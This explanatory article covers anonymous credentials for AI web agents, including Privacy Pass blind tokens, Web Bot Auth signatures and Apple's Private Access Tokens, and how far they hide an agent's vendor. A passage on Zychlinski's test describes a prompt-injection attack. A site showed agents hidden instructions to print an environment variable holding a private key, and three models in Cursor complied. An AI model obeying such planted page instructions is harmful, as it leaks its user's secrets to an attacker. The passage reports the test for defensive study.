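# Anonymous credentials for AI agents: proving an agent is legitimate without naming its vendor

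## Why a site wants proof and why an agent may want to hide its vendor

An anonymous credential lets a program prove, without revealing its name, that a trusted party has checked it. The idea dates from the cryptography of the 1980s. Under Privacy Pass, a standard already used at scale, a browser gives a website a token (a single-use credential) to show that it has passed a check, such as solving a puzzle. Cloudflare, which filters traffic for many websites, reports in *Moving past bots vs. humans* (2026) that billions of tokens a day are used across its network, mostly for services that relay people's browsing to protect their privacy. Since 2025 engineers have been trying to extend the idea to AI agents, the programs that browse, fill in forms and buy things on a user's behalf, but most of that work is still in draft.

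Suppose someone asks an AI assistant to find size 42 walking boots for under €120. The company that makes the assistant is its vendor. The assistant runs a browser (the client) on a cloud server, and the browser requests the boots page from an online shop (the site). The shop's server receives an IP address in a data centre, a line of text that names a browser, and little else.

Requests like this are no longer rare. Meta's Muse, a personal assistant that works from its own virtual machine, made 29.1 million requests in its first 12 days of full availability, according to Help Net Security's *Half the AI bot traffic hammering your website comes from Meta* (2026). In a sample of them, 99.3% came from cloud and content-delivery infrastructure, and 8.9% went to logins, payment pages, carts, forms and the like. (The numbers come from DataDome, which sells bot detection and sees only its own customers'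 traffic.)

The shop's operator wants to know whether anyone vouches for this visitor, how much it can do before something stops it, and who is responsible if it orders forty pairs on a stolen card. The operator can't tell from the request alone, since any program can copy the text that identifies a well-known agent. Help Net Security's *Nearly two-thirds of tested websites fail every bot test* (2026) points out that an honest assistant checking an order can at first look just like a thief trying out passwords. Sites also start out suspicious of agents. A presentation on reCAPTCHA at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards, called agents "guilty by association" because anti-abuse systems have long treated automation as a sign of abuse.

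Knowing the vendor's name would help with part of this, because the site's operator could let that vendor's agents in, cap their requests, or complain to the vendor. But the operator could also turn those agents away or send them a different page than other visitors get. The user who wanted boots has no say in how the site treats the agent and may never see the page.

### Web Bot Auth: the agent gives its name

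The main scheme for giving the vendor's name is Web Bot Auth, which uses digital signatures. A digital signature is a number computed from a message and a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the holder of the secret key signed the message and that nobody has altered it since. Nobody can feasibly forge a signature without the secret key.

The exchange goes like this, as Meunier and Major set it out in *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (2026):

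1. The agent's operator creates a pair of keys, keeps the private one, and publishes the public one in a small file, usually at a fixed place on its own web domain.
2. For each request, the agent signs at least the name of the site it is visiting and the address of that key file. It sends along the signature, a note of what the signature covers and when it expires, and the address of the key file.
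3. The site fetches the file, finds the right key and checks the signature. It can keep a copy of the key, so that later requests cost it only the check.

The site ends up with an address and a key that belongs to that address. If the site's operator recognises the address's domain, the operator knows whose agent this is and can log, limit or block it by that address.

According to Meunier and Major, a valid signature proves only that someone who holds a key from that address signed the message. The site must still judge whether the agent is benign and whether anybody authorised the request. An operator with a bad record can drop one address and set up another. A signature that covers only the site's name works for any page on that site until it expires, so an eavesdropper who intercepts one can reuse it there. Meunier and Major recommend that signatures last no more than 24 hours.

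The signature gives the shop some of what it wanted to know. The vendor vouches for the agent, in the sense that it puts its name to it. Limits apply to the address, so if the vendor uses one address for everybody, all its customers share one allowance. The shop can complain to the vendor about the forty pairs of boots, but the signature doesn't identify the customer who ordered them.

Companies are already using the scheme, although it is not yet a standard. *Meta's Muse agent gains a signed ID in a quiet test* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Cloudflare proposed it in May 2025 and that the IETF's working group adopted the document as a draft on 1 September 2026. Cloudflare wrote that OpenAI, Google, AWS and Cloudflare itself were signing requests from their platforms by April 2026. On the receiving side, Akamai's *Redefine Trust with Web Bot Authentication* says the company checks signatures on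 its own servers before a request reaches the customer's site, then lets the customer allow, challenge, delay or block the request.

Coverage is limited, however. Google signs only some requests from some of its agents and advises sites to keep relying on the older checks, according to Search Engine Journal's *Google Testing Web Bot Auth To Verify AI Agent Requests*. Meta appears to have started signing some of Muse's requests around 12 October 2026, without announcing it. Jérôme Segura of DataDome reported this in a LinkedIn post relayed by Rijo, saying the number of signed requests was still "relatively small" but giving no percentage. Lumar's *Web Bot Auth directory* rates the scheme as early production and "still niche on the open web".

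The name on the signature need not be the vendor's. Cloudflare has a category called "signed agents" for agents that end users direct. Cloudflare's *The age of agents* explains that the signer in this category is the infrastructure or remote browsing platform on which the agent runs. A small vendor that rents such a platform may therefore show the site the platform's name instead of its own. This is a side effect of hosting, so vendors should not count on it for privacy.

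Meunier and Major say outright that this is the wrong protocol for an agent that would rather not identify itself. Such an agent can disguise itself instead. Amazon's core complaint in its lawsuit against Perplexity is that Perplexity's Comet browser passes itself off as ordinary Chrome, according to Srinivasan (2026), in *AI Agents are Rewriting the Web's Rules of Engagement*. Disguise hides the vendor if it works, but the shop still has a visitor for whom nobody vouches.

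### Proof without a name

*Web bot auth Glossary* (Meunier, 2025) distinguishes between which organisation runs an agent, which user account it acts for, and whether it has some attribute the site cares about. Web Bot Auth identifies the organisation, and an ordinary login identifies the account. Anonymous credentials prove the attribute, such as that the client has passed a check or is still within its limit.

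*Anonymous Bot Authentication* (Rescorla and Barnes, 2026) proposes using anonymous credentials for web agents. An agent first registers with a party that checks it against some policy. It then shows each site that it holds a valid credential from that party, without revealing which registered agent it is. Rescorla and Barnes warn that the proposal, from July 2026, has not yet had significant security analysis.

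Showing that one holds a credential without showing the credential sounds contradictory. The tool that makes it possible in their design is a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces someone that a statement is true and reveals nothing else. The usual illustration has two balls, one red and one green and otherwise identical, and a colour-blind friend who doubts that they differ. The friend holds them behind his back, swaps them or doesn't, and shows them again. You tell him whether he swapped. If the balls were really the same colour you could only guess, and you would be right half the time; the chance of guessing right twenty times running is 1 in 2²⁰, about one in a million. After twenty correct answers he can be confident that the colours differ, and he still has no idea which ball is red. In a credential system, the statement is "an accepted issuer has signed a credential that I hold",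 where the issuer is the party whose key signs. (Some systems get a similar result more cheaply with blind signatures, where the issuer signs a token without seeing it.)

Unlinkability and the anonymity set describe how much such a system hides. Unlinkability means that nobody can tie two events to the same client, whether the events are two visits to the shop or the issuing of a credential and its later use. A system needs both kinds of unlinkability if the issuer and the shop might share their records. The anonymity set is everyone who, as far as the observer can tell, might have sent the request.

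A credential can hide which user an agent works for and still reveal its vendor. Suppose a vendor issues credentials to its ten million users, and a shop checks them against the vendor's key. The user's anonymity set is ten million, but the vendor's is one because the shop knows which company owns the key. To hide the vendor, several vendors must share an issuer, or the proof must conceal which of several accepted issuers signed the credential, a property known as issuer-hiding. Even then, a group of five vendors offers less protection than its size suggests if one of them sends nearly all the traffic.

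### Three kinds of altered content

How much this helps the person buying boots depends on what the shop does with the information and whom it wants to single out.

A shop might change the page for all agents. The change can be harmless (a plain page without pictures or pop-ups) or hostile (a higher price, or hidden text meant to hijack the agent). Hiding the vendor prevents neither, because the shop only needs to know that the visitor is an agent, and a credential that only agents carry would confirm that. Rescorla and Barnes say their design supports separate content for bots and humans, but this depends on whether the party that vouches for bots also vouches for people, and on whether the proof conceals that party.

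A shop might also alter the page for one vendor's agents, and for that it needs the vendor's name. Meunier and Major include "providing different content to bots" in their table of uses for Web Bot Auth, and the site only has to recognise a given address to do it. Sellers have a commercial motive, since models can favour different parts of a page. *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025) tested buying agents in a mock shop where products appeared in shuffled positions. All the models favoured the top row, but GPT-4.1 leaned towards the left of the page, Claude Sonnet 4 towards the centre and Gemini 2.5 Flash towards the right, according to a summary by Columbia Business School, which advises sellers to consider which agent they want to appeal to. An article in Harvard Business Review (2026) goes further and tells marketers to treat each AI model as its own market segment and adapt promotions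 to the visiting agent. Newer models have since replaced the ones in the mock shop, so those particular habits may be gone, but sellers still have an incentive to look for new ones.

Leaving the vendor's name out of the credential can prevent this kind of tailoring, but only if the shop can't identify the vendor in other ways, such as from the agent's internet address or the quirks of its browser.

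Finally, the shop might change the page for one user, for example by showing a higher price to someone who has returned to the same boots three times. To do this, it must recognise the user, which it can do through a cookie or a login regardless of who made the agent. Hiding the vendor therefore doesn't prevent this kind of targeting. Unlinkable credentials remove one way to recognise the user, but the shop can still recognise a user who signs in.

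Sites are meanwhile asking for more information about users, for reasons that have little to do with pricing. Cloudflare's *Agents aren't humans (but they kinda are)* (2026) addresses the problem that an agent acting for millions of people looks to a server like an intermediary that hides them all. *Websites pay for nearly all 14 AI agent problems, Cloudflare argues* (Rijo, 2026) describes one answer, a Hashed User ID that lets a site act on a single account behind a shared agent. The shop could then block the boot thief without affecting the vendor's other customers. But any label that stays the same across visits so that a site can block one person also lets the site show that person a customized page.

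### A test of a page altered for agents

Nobody seems to know how often sites do any of this to agents. *A Whole New World* (Zychlinski, 2025) demonstrates that the hostile version works and suggests large-scale crawling to find out how often sites treat agents in any of these ways.

Zychlinski, who works at the software company JFrog, built an internal website that looked like documentation for programmers. A script on the server judged whether each visitor was a person or an agent. It showed people the documentation, but sent agents a page with instructions to authenticate by providing the value of a particular environment variable, a setting stored on the user's machine that in this case held a private key. The page also included the command to print the key, which Zychlinski admits made it look more suspicious. He sent the coding tool Cursor to the site with three models, Claude 4 Sonnet,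 GPT-5 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the attack succeeded with all three.

The test was small. Zychlinski doesn't give the number of trials, and he didn't show the same page to both agents and people, so the result can't separate the effect of the disguise from how easily the models can be tricked. The disguise mainly keeps the user from noticing. All three models are at least a year old, and a coding tool with access to a user's machine can leak more than a shopping agent can. The test does establish that a server can detect an agent, show it something its user would not see, and get a secret in return.

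It also falls under content for all agents. The server made the same demand of models from three companies and only had to detect that a visitor was an agent, so a credential that hid the vendor would have made no difference. Zychlinski also describes, but didn't test, an attack in which the attacker identifies the specific model and exploits its known weaknesses. Hiding the vendor would make that attack harder.

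## Single-use tokens signed blind

The simplest credential for an agent would be a ticket with a serial number, which the issuer signs after checking the agent. The shop accepts any ticket with a valid signature. But the issuer knows which agent got ticket 4071 and the shop knows which boots its holder looked at, so they can compare records and link the agent to its browsing. Without serial numbers, an agent could copy one ticket and reuse it without the shop noticing.

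The cryptographer David Chaum solved this problem in the early 1980s, while working on electronic payments that a bank couldn't trace. In his scheme, the client makes up the serial number and the issuer signs it without seeing it. Chaum compared this to signing an envelope lined with carbon paper. The issuer signs the outside, the signature presses through onto a slip of paper inside, and the client takes the slip out. The issuer can later recognise its signature on the slip, even though it has never seen the slip before.

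### Signing a number without seeing it

Denis, Jacobs and Wood, in *RSA Blind Signatures*, specify the version that Privacy Pass uses. It builds on RSA, a signature system from the 1970s. The issuer publishes two numbers, n and e, and keeps a third, d, secret. It picks them so that if you raise a number to the power e and then raise the result to the power d, keeping only the remainder after dividing by n each time, you get the original number back. ("Mod n" means "keep only the remainder after dividing by n".)

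With toy numbers, let n = 3233, e = 17 and d = 2753. The agent wants a token signed:

1. The agent makes up a random token and hashes it, which means running it through a function that turns any message into a number of fixed size and is impractical to reverse. Say the hash is m = 855.
2. The agent picks a random blinding factor, r = 7. It computes 7¹⁷ mod 3233 = 2369 and multiplies the hash by it: 855 × 2369 mod 3233 = 1637. It sends 1637 to the issuer.
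3. The issuer raises 1637 to its secret power: 1637²⁷⁵³ mod 3233 = 861. It sends back 861.
4. The agent removes the 7. Dividing by 7 here means multiplying by 462, because 7 × 462 = 3234, which leaves a remainder of 1. So the signature is s = 861 × 462 mod 3233 = 123.
5. The agent later gives the shop the token and the signature 123. The shop hashes the token, gets 855, and checks that 123¹⁷ mod 3233 = 855.

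The trick is in step 2. The agent multiplied by r raised to the power e, and the issuer's secret power undoes e:

(m · rᵉ)ᵈ = mᵈ · r (mod n)

The right-hand side is the signature the agent wanted, mᵈ, times a number that only the agent knows. In the example, 123 × 7 = 861.

Anyone can factor 3233 into 53 × 61 and work out d, so real keys are far larger. Privacy Pass uses an n of 2,048 bits, or 256 bytes. The agent also pads the hash in a standard way before blinding it. At the end, it checks the finished signature to catch an invalid response from the issuer.

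The hash prevents an easy forgery. Anyone can choose a signature first, say 2, and compute 2¹⁷ mod 3233 = 1752. The pair (1752, 2) passes the arithmetic check, but the forger still needs a token whose hash is 1752. A few thousand guesses would probably find one with these toy numbers, but the search is infeasible with real ones. Denis and colleagues cite a proof by Anna Lysyanskaya that a client who has obtained some number of signatures cannot produce more valid tokens than that. The proof treats the hash as perfectly random and assumes that a problem closely related to breaking RSA is hard.

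### Why the issuer cannot recognise the token

Suppose the issuer logs everything and the shop hands over its records too. The issuer's log shows that it received 1637 from an agent and returned 861. The shop's log has two tokens from different agents, one with the signature 123 and the other with the signature 2. Which token came from the 1637 request?

The signature 123 fits if the blinding factor was 7, since 123 × 7 = 861, and the signature 2 fits if it was 2047, since 2 × 2047 = 4094, which leaves a remainder of 861 when divided by 3233. The agent chose the factor at random, so 7 and 2047 were equally likely. Every token in the shop's log fits each signing request with exactly one blinding factor, so the log doesn't help the issuer match tokens to requests.

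A faster computer wouldn't help the issuer work out what it signed, because the information isn't in what it received. *The Privacy Pass Architecture* (Davidson, Iyengar and Wood, 2024) requires that every way of issuing tokens keep the issuer from learning anything about what it signs for the client, whatever anyone later discovers about the underlying mathematics.

Denis and colleagues explain that a malicious issuer can publish a malformed key and use it to test guesses about the blinded message. The client can defend against this by including something in the message that the issuer can't guess. Every Privacy Pass token includes 32 random bytes chosen by the client, which should be enough.

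An issuer can also cheat by giving each agent a different valid key. Any token that verifies under an agent's key then identifies that agent, even if the token was blinded well. Davidson and colleagues therefore tell clients to check that everyone gets the same key. The message format in *Privacy Pass Issuance Protocols*, by Celi, Davidson and colleagues, also helps a little, because the client names the key it wants by only the last 8 bits of the key's identifier. Those bits allow 256 values, too few to label millions of clients individually.

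The blinding covers only the token. If the agent collects and spends a token from the same internet address, the issuer and the shop can match the addresses. They can also match times. An agent that collects a token at 12:00:01 and spends it at 12:00:02 is easy to find if nobody else collected one in that second.

One goal of the architecture document is that the site can't connect a visit to the issuing of its token, even with help from the issuer and from the attester, the party that checks the client. In *Secdir last call review of draft-ietf-privacypass-architecture-13*, written for the IETF's security directorate, Smith (2023) objected that this conclusion doesn't follow if the parties collude and hold overlapping information about the client. He has a point. The blind signature still prevents linking when the parties collude, but they could link the two events by comparing times, addresses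 and account details. The published version tells clients to separate collecting tokens from spending them, either by waiting or by connecting through a service that hides their address. It assumes that separately run parties don't collude, and leaves others to work out how to enforce this.

### Tokens that only the key holder can check

Privacy Pass has a second kind of token, based on a verifiable oblivious pseudorandom function (VOPRF). A pseudorandom function uses a secret key to turn an input into an output that looks random to anyone without the key. In a VOPRF, the key holder computes the output for a client without seeing the input ("oblivious") and proves that it used the right key ("verifiable").

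Another toy example, with arithmetic mod 23, shows the difference from RSA. The issuer has the secret key 4 and publishes 2⁴ mod 23 = 16 as its public key.

The agent's token hashes to 3. The agent picks a random exponent, 5, and sends 3⁵ mod 23 = 13. The issuer raises that to its secret key, 4, and returns 13⁴ mod 23 = 18. To undo the 5, the agent computes 18⁹ mod 23 = 12. (The 9 works because 5 × 9 = 45 = 4 × 11 + 1, and every number raised to a power here has an 11th power equal to 1 mod 23.) Applying the secret key directly to the hash gives the same result, 3⁴ mod 23 = 12. The agent hashes 12 together with the token, and the result takes the place of the signature.

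The issuer also sends a short zero-knowledge proof that the same power turns 13 into 18 and 2 into 16. Without this proof, the issuer could use a different key for each agent and recognise the tokens later by checking which key fits. The real protocol follows the same steps with points on an elliptic curve, where the numbers are too large for anyone to recover the key.

To check the token, the shop can hash it and get 3, but it needs the secret 4 to get from 3 to 12. The public key, 16, doesn't help. In the RSA example, the shop needed only 17 and 3233, which are public.

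If the issuer of VOPRF tokens gives a shop its secret key, the shop can make tokens as well as check them, and could spend them at any other shop that trusts the same key. If the issuer keeps the key, the shop must send it every token for checking, and the issuer learns where agents spend their tokens. VOPRF tokens therefore suit cases where one company both issues and checks them, as Cloudflare can for its customers' sites.

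Celi and colleagues point out that with blind RSA, a site can accept an issuer's tokens without asking the issuer's permission or even telling it. But the tokens are larger, because the part that proves a token valid takes up 256 bytes with RSA, compared with 48 with the VOPRF.

### How a shop asks for a token

*The Privacy Pass HTTP Authentication Scheme* (Pauly, Valdez and Wood, 2024) describes how the agent and the shop exchange all this over HTTP.

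When the agent requests the boots page, the shop's server returns a refusal with a challenge in a header called WWW-Authenticate. The challenge gives the token type and the name of an issuer the shop trusts. It may also list the sites where the token will be valid and include a 32-byte value called the redemption context, which ties the token to a particular occasion. The issuer's public key usually comes with the challenge.

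The agent checks that the challenge makes sense. For example, if the challenge lists sites, the shop must be among them. If the agent already has a matching token, it can use that. Otherwise it goes to an attester, passes the attester's check, and gets a token signed by the named issuer in a single exchange of messages. Then it requests the page again with the token in the Authorization header.

The token contains its type, the client's 32 random bytes, a hash of the challenge, an identifier for the issuer's key, and the signature. With blind RSA, it is 354 bytes long. The issuer received the hash of the challenge only in blinded form, so it doesn't learn from the hash which shop the agent is visiting.

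The shop's server checks the signature and the hash of the challenge, then looks up the 32 random bytes in a list of those it has already seen. If it finds them, someone has already used the token, and the server can refuse it. The random bytes work as a nullifier, a value that reveals a second use of the same credential without revealing who holds it. They serve the same purpose as the ticket's serial number, except that the issuer never saw them.

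The redemption context determines how long the server must keep its list of spent tokens. If the challenge has no context, the agent can collect tokens in advance and spend them later, so every server that accepts them must share one list and keep it until the issuer's key expires. If the challenge includes a fresh random context, a token works only for that challenge and the server has much less to store. But the agent has to collect the token on the spot, which slows it down and makes it easier to link the token's issuance to its use by their timing. A shop that wants to protect its visitors' privacy should accept tokens collected in advance and keep the longer list.

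Tokens collected in advance carry risks too. If they work at many sites, a malicious site can take a challenge from the boot shop, pass it to a visiting agent, and spend the agent's token at the shop. It can also keep asking for tokens until the agent runs out. Tying tokens to one shop stops both attacks, but not what Davidson and colleagues call a hoarding attack, in which many clients collect tokens and give them all to one client. Someone with a thousand accounts could give a single scraper a thousand allowances, and the shop would have trouble telling it from a thousand separate visitors.

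After the exchange, the shop knows which issuer signed the token and that the token is valid. Basic tokens convey "only a single bit of information", according to the IETF draft *Issuance Protocols Public Metadata* (2026), which would let tokens carry extra facts agreed when the issuer signs them. Without such facts, the shop can't learn from a token that the agent has a €120 budget, or even that it is an agent.

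### From Tor users to millions of websites

Privacy Pass began as a way to reduce how many CAPTCHAs people had to solve. Users of Tor, a network that hides people's internet addresses, saw them often because they shared addresses with abusers. In 2017 Cloudflare released Chrome and Firefox extensions that gave users a supply of tokens to spend instead of solving more CAPTCHAs. Davidson, Goldberg and colleagues described the design in a 2018 paper, *Privacy Pass: Bypassing Internet Challenges Anonymously*. It used VOPRF tokens, which were suitable at the time because Cloudflare ran the check, issued the tokens and accepted them.

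In 2022 Apple devices began to get tokens based on their own hardware, called Private Access Tokens, with no extension to install. The IETF published the protocol in three documents in June 2024. The documents on the HTTP exchange and on issuing tokens are proposed standards, and the one on architecture is informational. The document on issuing relies on the blind RSA specification, which comes from the IETF's research counterpart and isn't a standard.

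Figures on use come mostly from Cloudflare. Shortly before the 2024 standards, it reported hundreds of thousands of downloads of its extension and said millions of websites offered Privacy Pass through its firewall and bot-management products. The website figure counts sites where tokens could be used, which may be far more than the sites where they made any difference. The billions of tokens a day it reported in 2026 are better evidence of use. Denis and colleagues also list Google's VPN and Apple's Private Relay among the uses of RSA blind signatures. Persona, an identity-verification company, documents blind RSA tokens in a product called Relay but gives no figures for its use.

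### What single-use tokens can't do for agents

These deployments mostly vouch for people's browsers and devices. Cloudflare's *Anonymous credentials* (2025) describes how the same tokens might serve AI agents, with the AI platform as the attester. A user logs in to the platform, which lets that user's agent collect, say, 100 tokens an hour from an issuer. The agent spends one token per request, so the sites it visits can be sure no user makes more than 100 requests an hour. The platform has a reason to enforce the limit, because an issuer that sees it allowing too many tokens could stop trusting it.

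This was a thought experiment and not a launch, and Cloudflare concluded that blind signatures were unsuitable for the job. It gave three reasons.

One problem is the amount of data needed to issue tokens. For each blind RSA token, the agent sends 256 bytes and gets 256 back, so a thousand tokens take about 500 kilobytes. An agent that compares boots on thirty pages at each of twenty shops would need 600 tokens, or about 300 kilobytes, before counting the pages themselves. The VOPRF version uses less data, and the IETF draft *Batched Tokens* (2024) would let an agent collect many VOPRF tokens at once, with one proof shared among them. But the agent still has to send a separate blinded value for every token, so the data grows roughly in proportion to the number of tokens. A shop could instead take one token and set a cookie for the rest of the visit. That saves tokens, but the token no longer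 limits how many pages the agent requests. Cloudflare called the overhead manageable but not ideal, and it is the least serious of the three problems.

Limits for each shop are harder. Suppose each user's agent should be able to make 100 requests an hour at each of twenty shops. The issuer can't see which shop a token is for, so it can limit only the total. If it gives every agent 100 tokens, an agent that visits all twenty shops averages five requests at each. If it gives out 2,000, a scraper can spend them all at one shop. An agent could reuse the same 100 tokens at every shop if the tokens aren't tied to one site and each shop keeps its own list of spent ones. But if two shops compared their lists, they would find the same random bytes on both and know that the same agent had visited them, so reusing tokens gives up the privacy that blinding was meant to provide.

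The last problem is that nobody can revoke just one misbehaving client's tokens. Cloudflare notes that a token stays valid for as long as the issuer's key does. Suppose the boot thief's agent uses its first token of the hour to order forty pairs. The shop can refuse the order, but the agent still has 99 tokens, and the next one it uses will look like any other visitor's. The issuer could retire its key, but that would cancel every honest agent's tokens too. The hourly allowance limits the damage only until the thief collects another hundred. The shop can't get the thief cut off by sending the token to the vendor, because the vendor can't tell which account it came from.

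## Who vouches for the agent, and where its vendor appears

A blind signature hides which client received a token, but someone still has to decide who gets one. With Private Access Tokens, which Apple introduced in 2022, Apple decides. The scheme was built for people's phones and laptops, but its roles are clearly separated, which makes it easy to see who learns what before adding an AI vendor.

### Apple's Private Access Tokens

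Pauly (2022), in *Replace CAPTCHAs with Private Access Tokens*, a talk for Apple's developers, goes through a visit from an iPhone:

1. The site sends a challenge that names an issuer it trusts. Cloudflare and Fastly, which both carry traffic for other companies' websites, were the first two issuers.
2. The phone blinds a token request and sends it to the attester, which Apple runs as part of iCloud. The attester checks certificates in the phone's Secure Enclave (a protected part of the hardware) and checks that the owner's Apple account is in good standing. It can also limit the rate of requests, to catch a phone that belongs to a farm of devices.
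3. If the phone passes, the attester forwards the blinded request to the issuer, which signs it on Apple's word.
4. The phone unblinds the signature and sends the finished token to the site.

Apple learns which phone and account asked for a token, and which issuer the site uses. It doesn't learn which site it is, as long as the issuer serves many sites. Pauly says each issuer must work with at least hundreds of servers. The issuer learns that Apple approved someone. The site learns that the token is valid and who issued it, and it sees the visitor's internet address as usual. It can also infer that the visitor has an Apple device and account, because Apple's attester vouches only for people who have both.

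Apple's attester checks a device and an account, and a program can operate both, so the tokens don't prove that a visitor is a person. hCaptcha, which sells CAPTCHAs, says attackers know very well how to automate phones, and it expects some of these tokens to come from them. Tatoris and Guerreiro had claimed in *Private Access Tokens*, Cloudflare's announcement of the scheme, that visitors could use the tokens to prove they were human.

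The assistant shopping for boots gets no token, because its browser runs on a cloud server. An agent on the user's Mac might get one if it used Apple's networking software, and the shop would then mistake the agent for an ordinary Mac user.

### If the attester and the issuer collude

In June 2026 Dennis Jackson, a cryptography engineer at Mozilla, credited Apple's scheme with having unlinkable tokens and showing that rate limits work. Jackson, who was promoting a rival design called PACT, also had two objections to Apple's scheme.

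Private Access Tokens depend on hardware whose maker has the final say over it. A token in effect shows the site that the visitor accepts Apple's rules about software. If many sites came to rely on such tokens, using the web would require expensive hardware from a handful of companies. Developers also depend on Apple when the tokens fail. In *Problem with Private Access Token (PAT)*, a thread on Apple's developer forum, a developer reports that from 3 October iPhones stopped answering the token challenge for all of an app's users. The fault later went away, but the developer had to ask Apple what had caused it.

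Jackson also objects that the obvious fix, letting other companies act as attesters, can't be done safely, because users must trust the attester and the issuer not to collude. If the two collude, he writes, they can track users, and in an open system one company could act as both.

Eric Rescorla takes the opposite view of the cryptography in *Private Access Tokens, also not great* (Educated Guesswork). He says the issuer, the attester and even the site can be the same party without that party being able to link a client's behaviour.

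They seem to be talking about different tokens. *Private Access Tokens* (Hendrickson, Iyengar and colleagues, 2021) is an early draft of the scheme. The same five engineers later drafted a rate-limited version in which the issuer has to learn something about the site. In that version, the attester knows who is asking and the issuer knows where they are going, so the two can put together a browsing history. Davidson and colleagues say in their architecture document for the IETF that one company shouldn't hold both roles in such a protocol. They allow it for plain blind-signed tokens, as long as clients take the usual precautions over timing and addresses.

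Pauly's talk appears to describe the plain tokens, so Rescorla is right about the signature. Jackson's worry is still partly justified, because Cloudflare and Fastly may handle the visit as well as sign the token. If the shop demands a fresh token, the visitor must be one of the devices that requested one between the challenge and the reply. If that interval lasts one second and 40 devices request tokens from the issuer during it, Apple and the issuer could pool their records and narrow the visitor down to 40 accounts.

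Pauly's talk came four years before Jackson's post, but parts of it bear on the objections. Pauly told sites to treat tokens as optional and to keep their pages working for devices that can't supply one. He also said that other companies would be able to become issuers, but he didn't mention other attesters, the role Jackson wants to open. Rescorla points out that other browsers could make their own arrangements with attesters.

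Google's Web Environment Integrity, which Google abandoned in 2023, would have revealed more to sites than Apple's tokens do. Jackson describes it as attesting to the browser as well as the operating system and the device, so a site could have kept a list of approved browsers. HTTP Toolkit calls Apple's tokens "exactly the same concept", and both systems do require a device to prove that it is legitimate. But the difference is large for an AI vendor, because an agent running in its vendor's own browser would have revealed the vendor to every site that requested an attestation.

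### Three vendors and a boot shop

Where the vendor appears depends on its role. Suppose agents from three vendors, Alder, Birch and Cedar, visit the boot shop. Alder's users pay €20 a month, Birch's sign up with a phone number, and Cedar's need only an email address. An issuer called Guild belongs to none of the vendors.

Guild could treat each vendor as its client. It would check the vendor and sign a batch of tokens, which the vendor would hand out to its agents. The shop checks each token against Guild's key and learns only that one of Guild's vendors sent the agent. Guild learns nothing about the users. But Guild's limit on tokens then applies to each vendor rather than each user. If every vendor gets a million tokens a day, Alder's ten million users get a tenth of a token each and Cedar's ten thousand users get a hundred. Guild could adjust the batches to the number of users, but it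 would have to trust the vendors' figures.

The vendor could instead be an attester, the role that Cloudflare suggested for AI platforms in 2025. Alder vouches for each account, and Guild signs the tokens blind. The shop still sees Guild's key, but now learns that an account at one of the three vendors is within its limit. Guild may well know which vendor vouched for each request, but it doesn't know who the user is.

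This works only if Guild signs for all three vendors with the same key. Davidson and colleagues note that using N different keys adds log₂ N bits of information to a token. Three keys, one per vendor, would add about 1.6 bits, enough to identify the vendor every time.

Separating the attester from the site also protects privacy less for agents than for phones. Apple's attester doesn't learn which sites an iPhone visits, but Alder runs the browser on its own servers, so it can see every page its agents open even if the token hides the shop.

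Third, the vendor could issue the tokens itself. The shop can then identify Alder by its key, although the tokens still don't show which of Alder's users is visiting. The shop could even ask for a token from each vendor in turn and see which one the agent can supply. With an issuer-hiding proof, Alder could still sign with its own key but show only that one of the three vendors had signed the token.

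Jackson suggests that an agent could instead carry its user's credentials, leaving the vendor out, and that a VPN company, for example, could vouch for its subscribers. A site couldn't tell from such a credential whether the user or the agent was visiting, according to *Moderation of unLinkable Endorsements (MoLE) Architecture* (Schlesinger, Jackson and Meunier, 2026), an individual draft that sets out the design behind PACT. The user would bear the consequences of whatever the agent did. If the agent ran in the cloud, the user would also have to let the vendor's servers use the credential.

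| Vendor's role | Key that signed the token | What the shop learns from it | Whose use it limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Client of an independent issuer | Guild's | One of the three vendors sent the agent | The vendor's |
| Attester behind a shared issuer | Guild's | An account at one of the three is within its limit | The account holder's |
| Issuer | Alder's, Birch's or Cedar's | An account at that vendor is within its limit | The account holder's |
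| None | The VPN company's, say | A VPN subscriber is within the limit | The subscriber's |

Cloudflare and Mozilla have only proposed the arrangements they describe for agents. Apple's scheme for phones is the nearest thing in use.

### Why rivals rarely share an issuer

The shared issuer looks like the best of these options for a vendor that wants to stay hidden, because each user gets a separate limit and the shop never sees the vendor's name. However, Cedar is a problem for this approach.

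Suppose a spammer opens 5,000 Cedar accounts, and each account can collect 100 tokens an hour. The shop could then get up to half a million unwanted requests an hour, all with valid Guild tokens. It can't block only the requests from Cedar accounts, because it can't tell which tokens went to them. Davidson and colleagues conclude that a site can't trust any of an issuer's tokens while one of its attesters is compromised, including tokens that went to clients of the honest attesters. Guild can drop Cedar, but tokens it has already issued stay valid until it changes its key. Until then, the shop treats Alder's customers, who pay €20 a month, like spammers.

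Schlesinger and colleagues note that a highly trusted attester has little reason to tie itself to a less trusted one. They also say it is hard to get many attesters to agree on one issuer, because sites have different requirements. A newspaper might accept an email address, while a ticket seller wants a paid account. Any change to the issuer's list of attesters has to suit all of them, so in practice issuers tend to divide by how strict they are. If Guild split off a new issuer for paid accounts and Alder was the only vendor that qualified, the new issuer's key would identify Alder as surely as Alder's own key would.

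The engineers making this argument have a competing design, and they offer no survey of attesters who refused to share. Still, the known deployments fit their argument. Jackson says Privacy Pass has worked where a few parties agreed in advance on who issues tokens and who accepts them, citing services such as Apple's Private Relay and Kagi's private search.

In MoLE, each site (or a moderator acting for it) chooses which parties to accept, so the vendors don't have to agree on anything. Cedar is still a problem. Jackson concedes that because the shop can't see who vouched for a newcomer, it must start every newcomer at the same level, which in practice is the level that suits the weakest party on its list.

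### What the voucher can rest on

A limit on each client does little if one person can become many clients. Schlesinger and colleagues note that if a malicious user can make X requests before losing a credential, and can get E endorsements for new credentials, the user can make X × E requests in all. With a limit of 100 requests and a thousand accounts, that is 100,000 requests. So whoever vouches for the agent must check something that is hard to obtain in bulk.

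A genuine device is fairly hard to obtain in bulk, but cloud agents don't have one, so a paid account suits them better. Jackson argues for subscriptions because they cost an attacker as much as they cost a real user. Porcelli (2026) makes the same observation in *Clear Human Web* but treats it as a weakness.

Which of them is right depends on the allowance. At 100 tokens an hour, Alder's €20 subscription provides 72,000 tokens in a 30-day month, or about 28 cents per thousand. According to research Porcelli cites, people were solving CAPTCHAs for as little as a dollar per thousand in 2010. A vendor with an allowance that generous could sell access for less than the CAPTCHA solvers charged. At 10 tokens an hour, the price rises to €2.78 per thousand, which might deter someone copying a whole catalogue but would not deter a card thief, who needs only one session.

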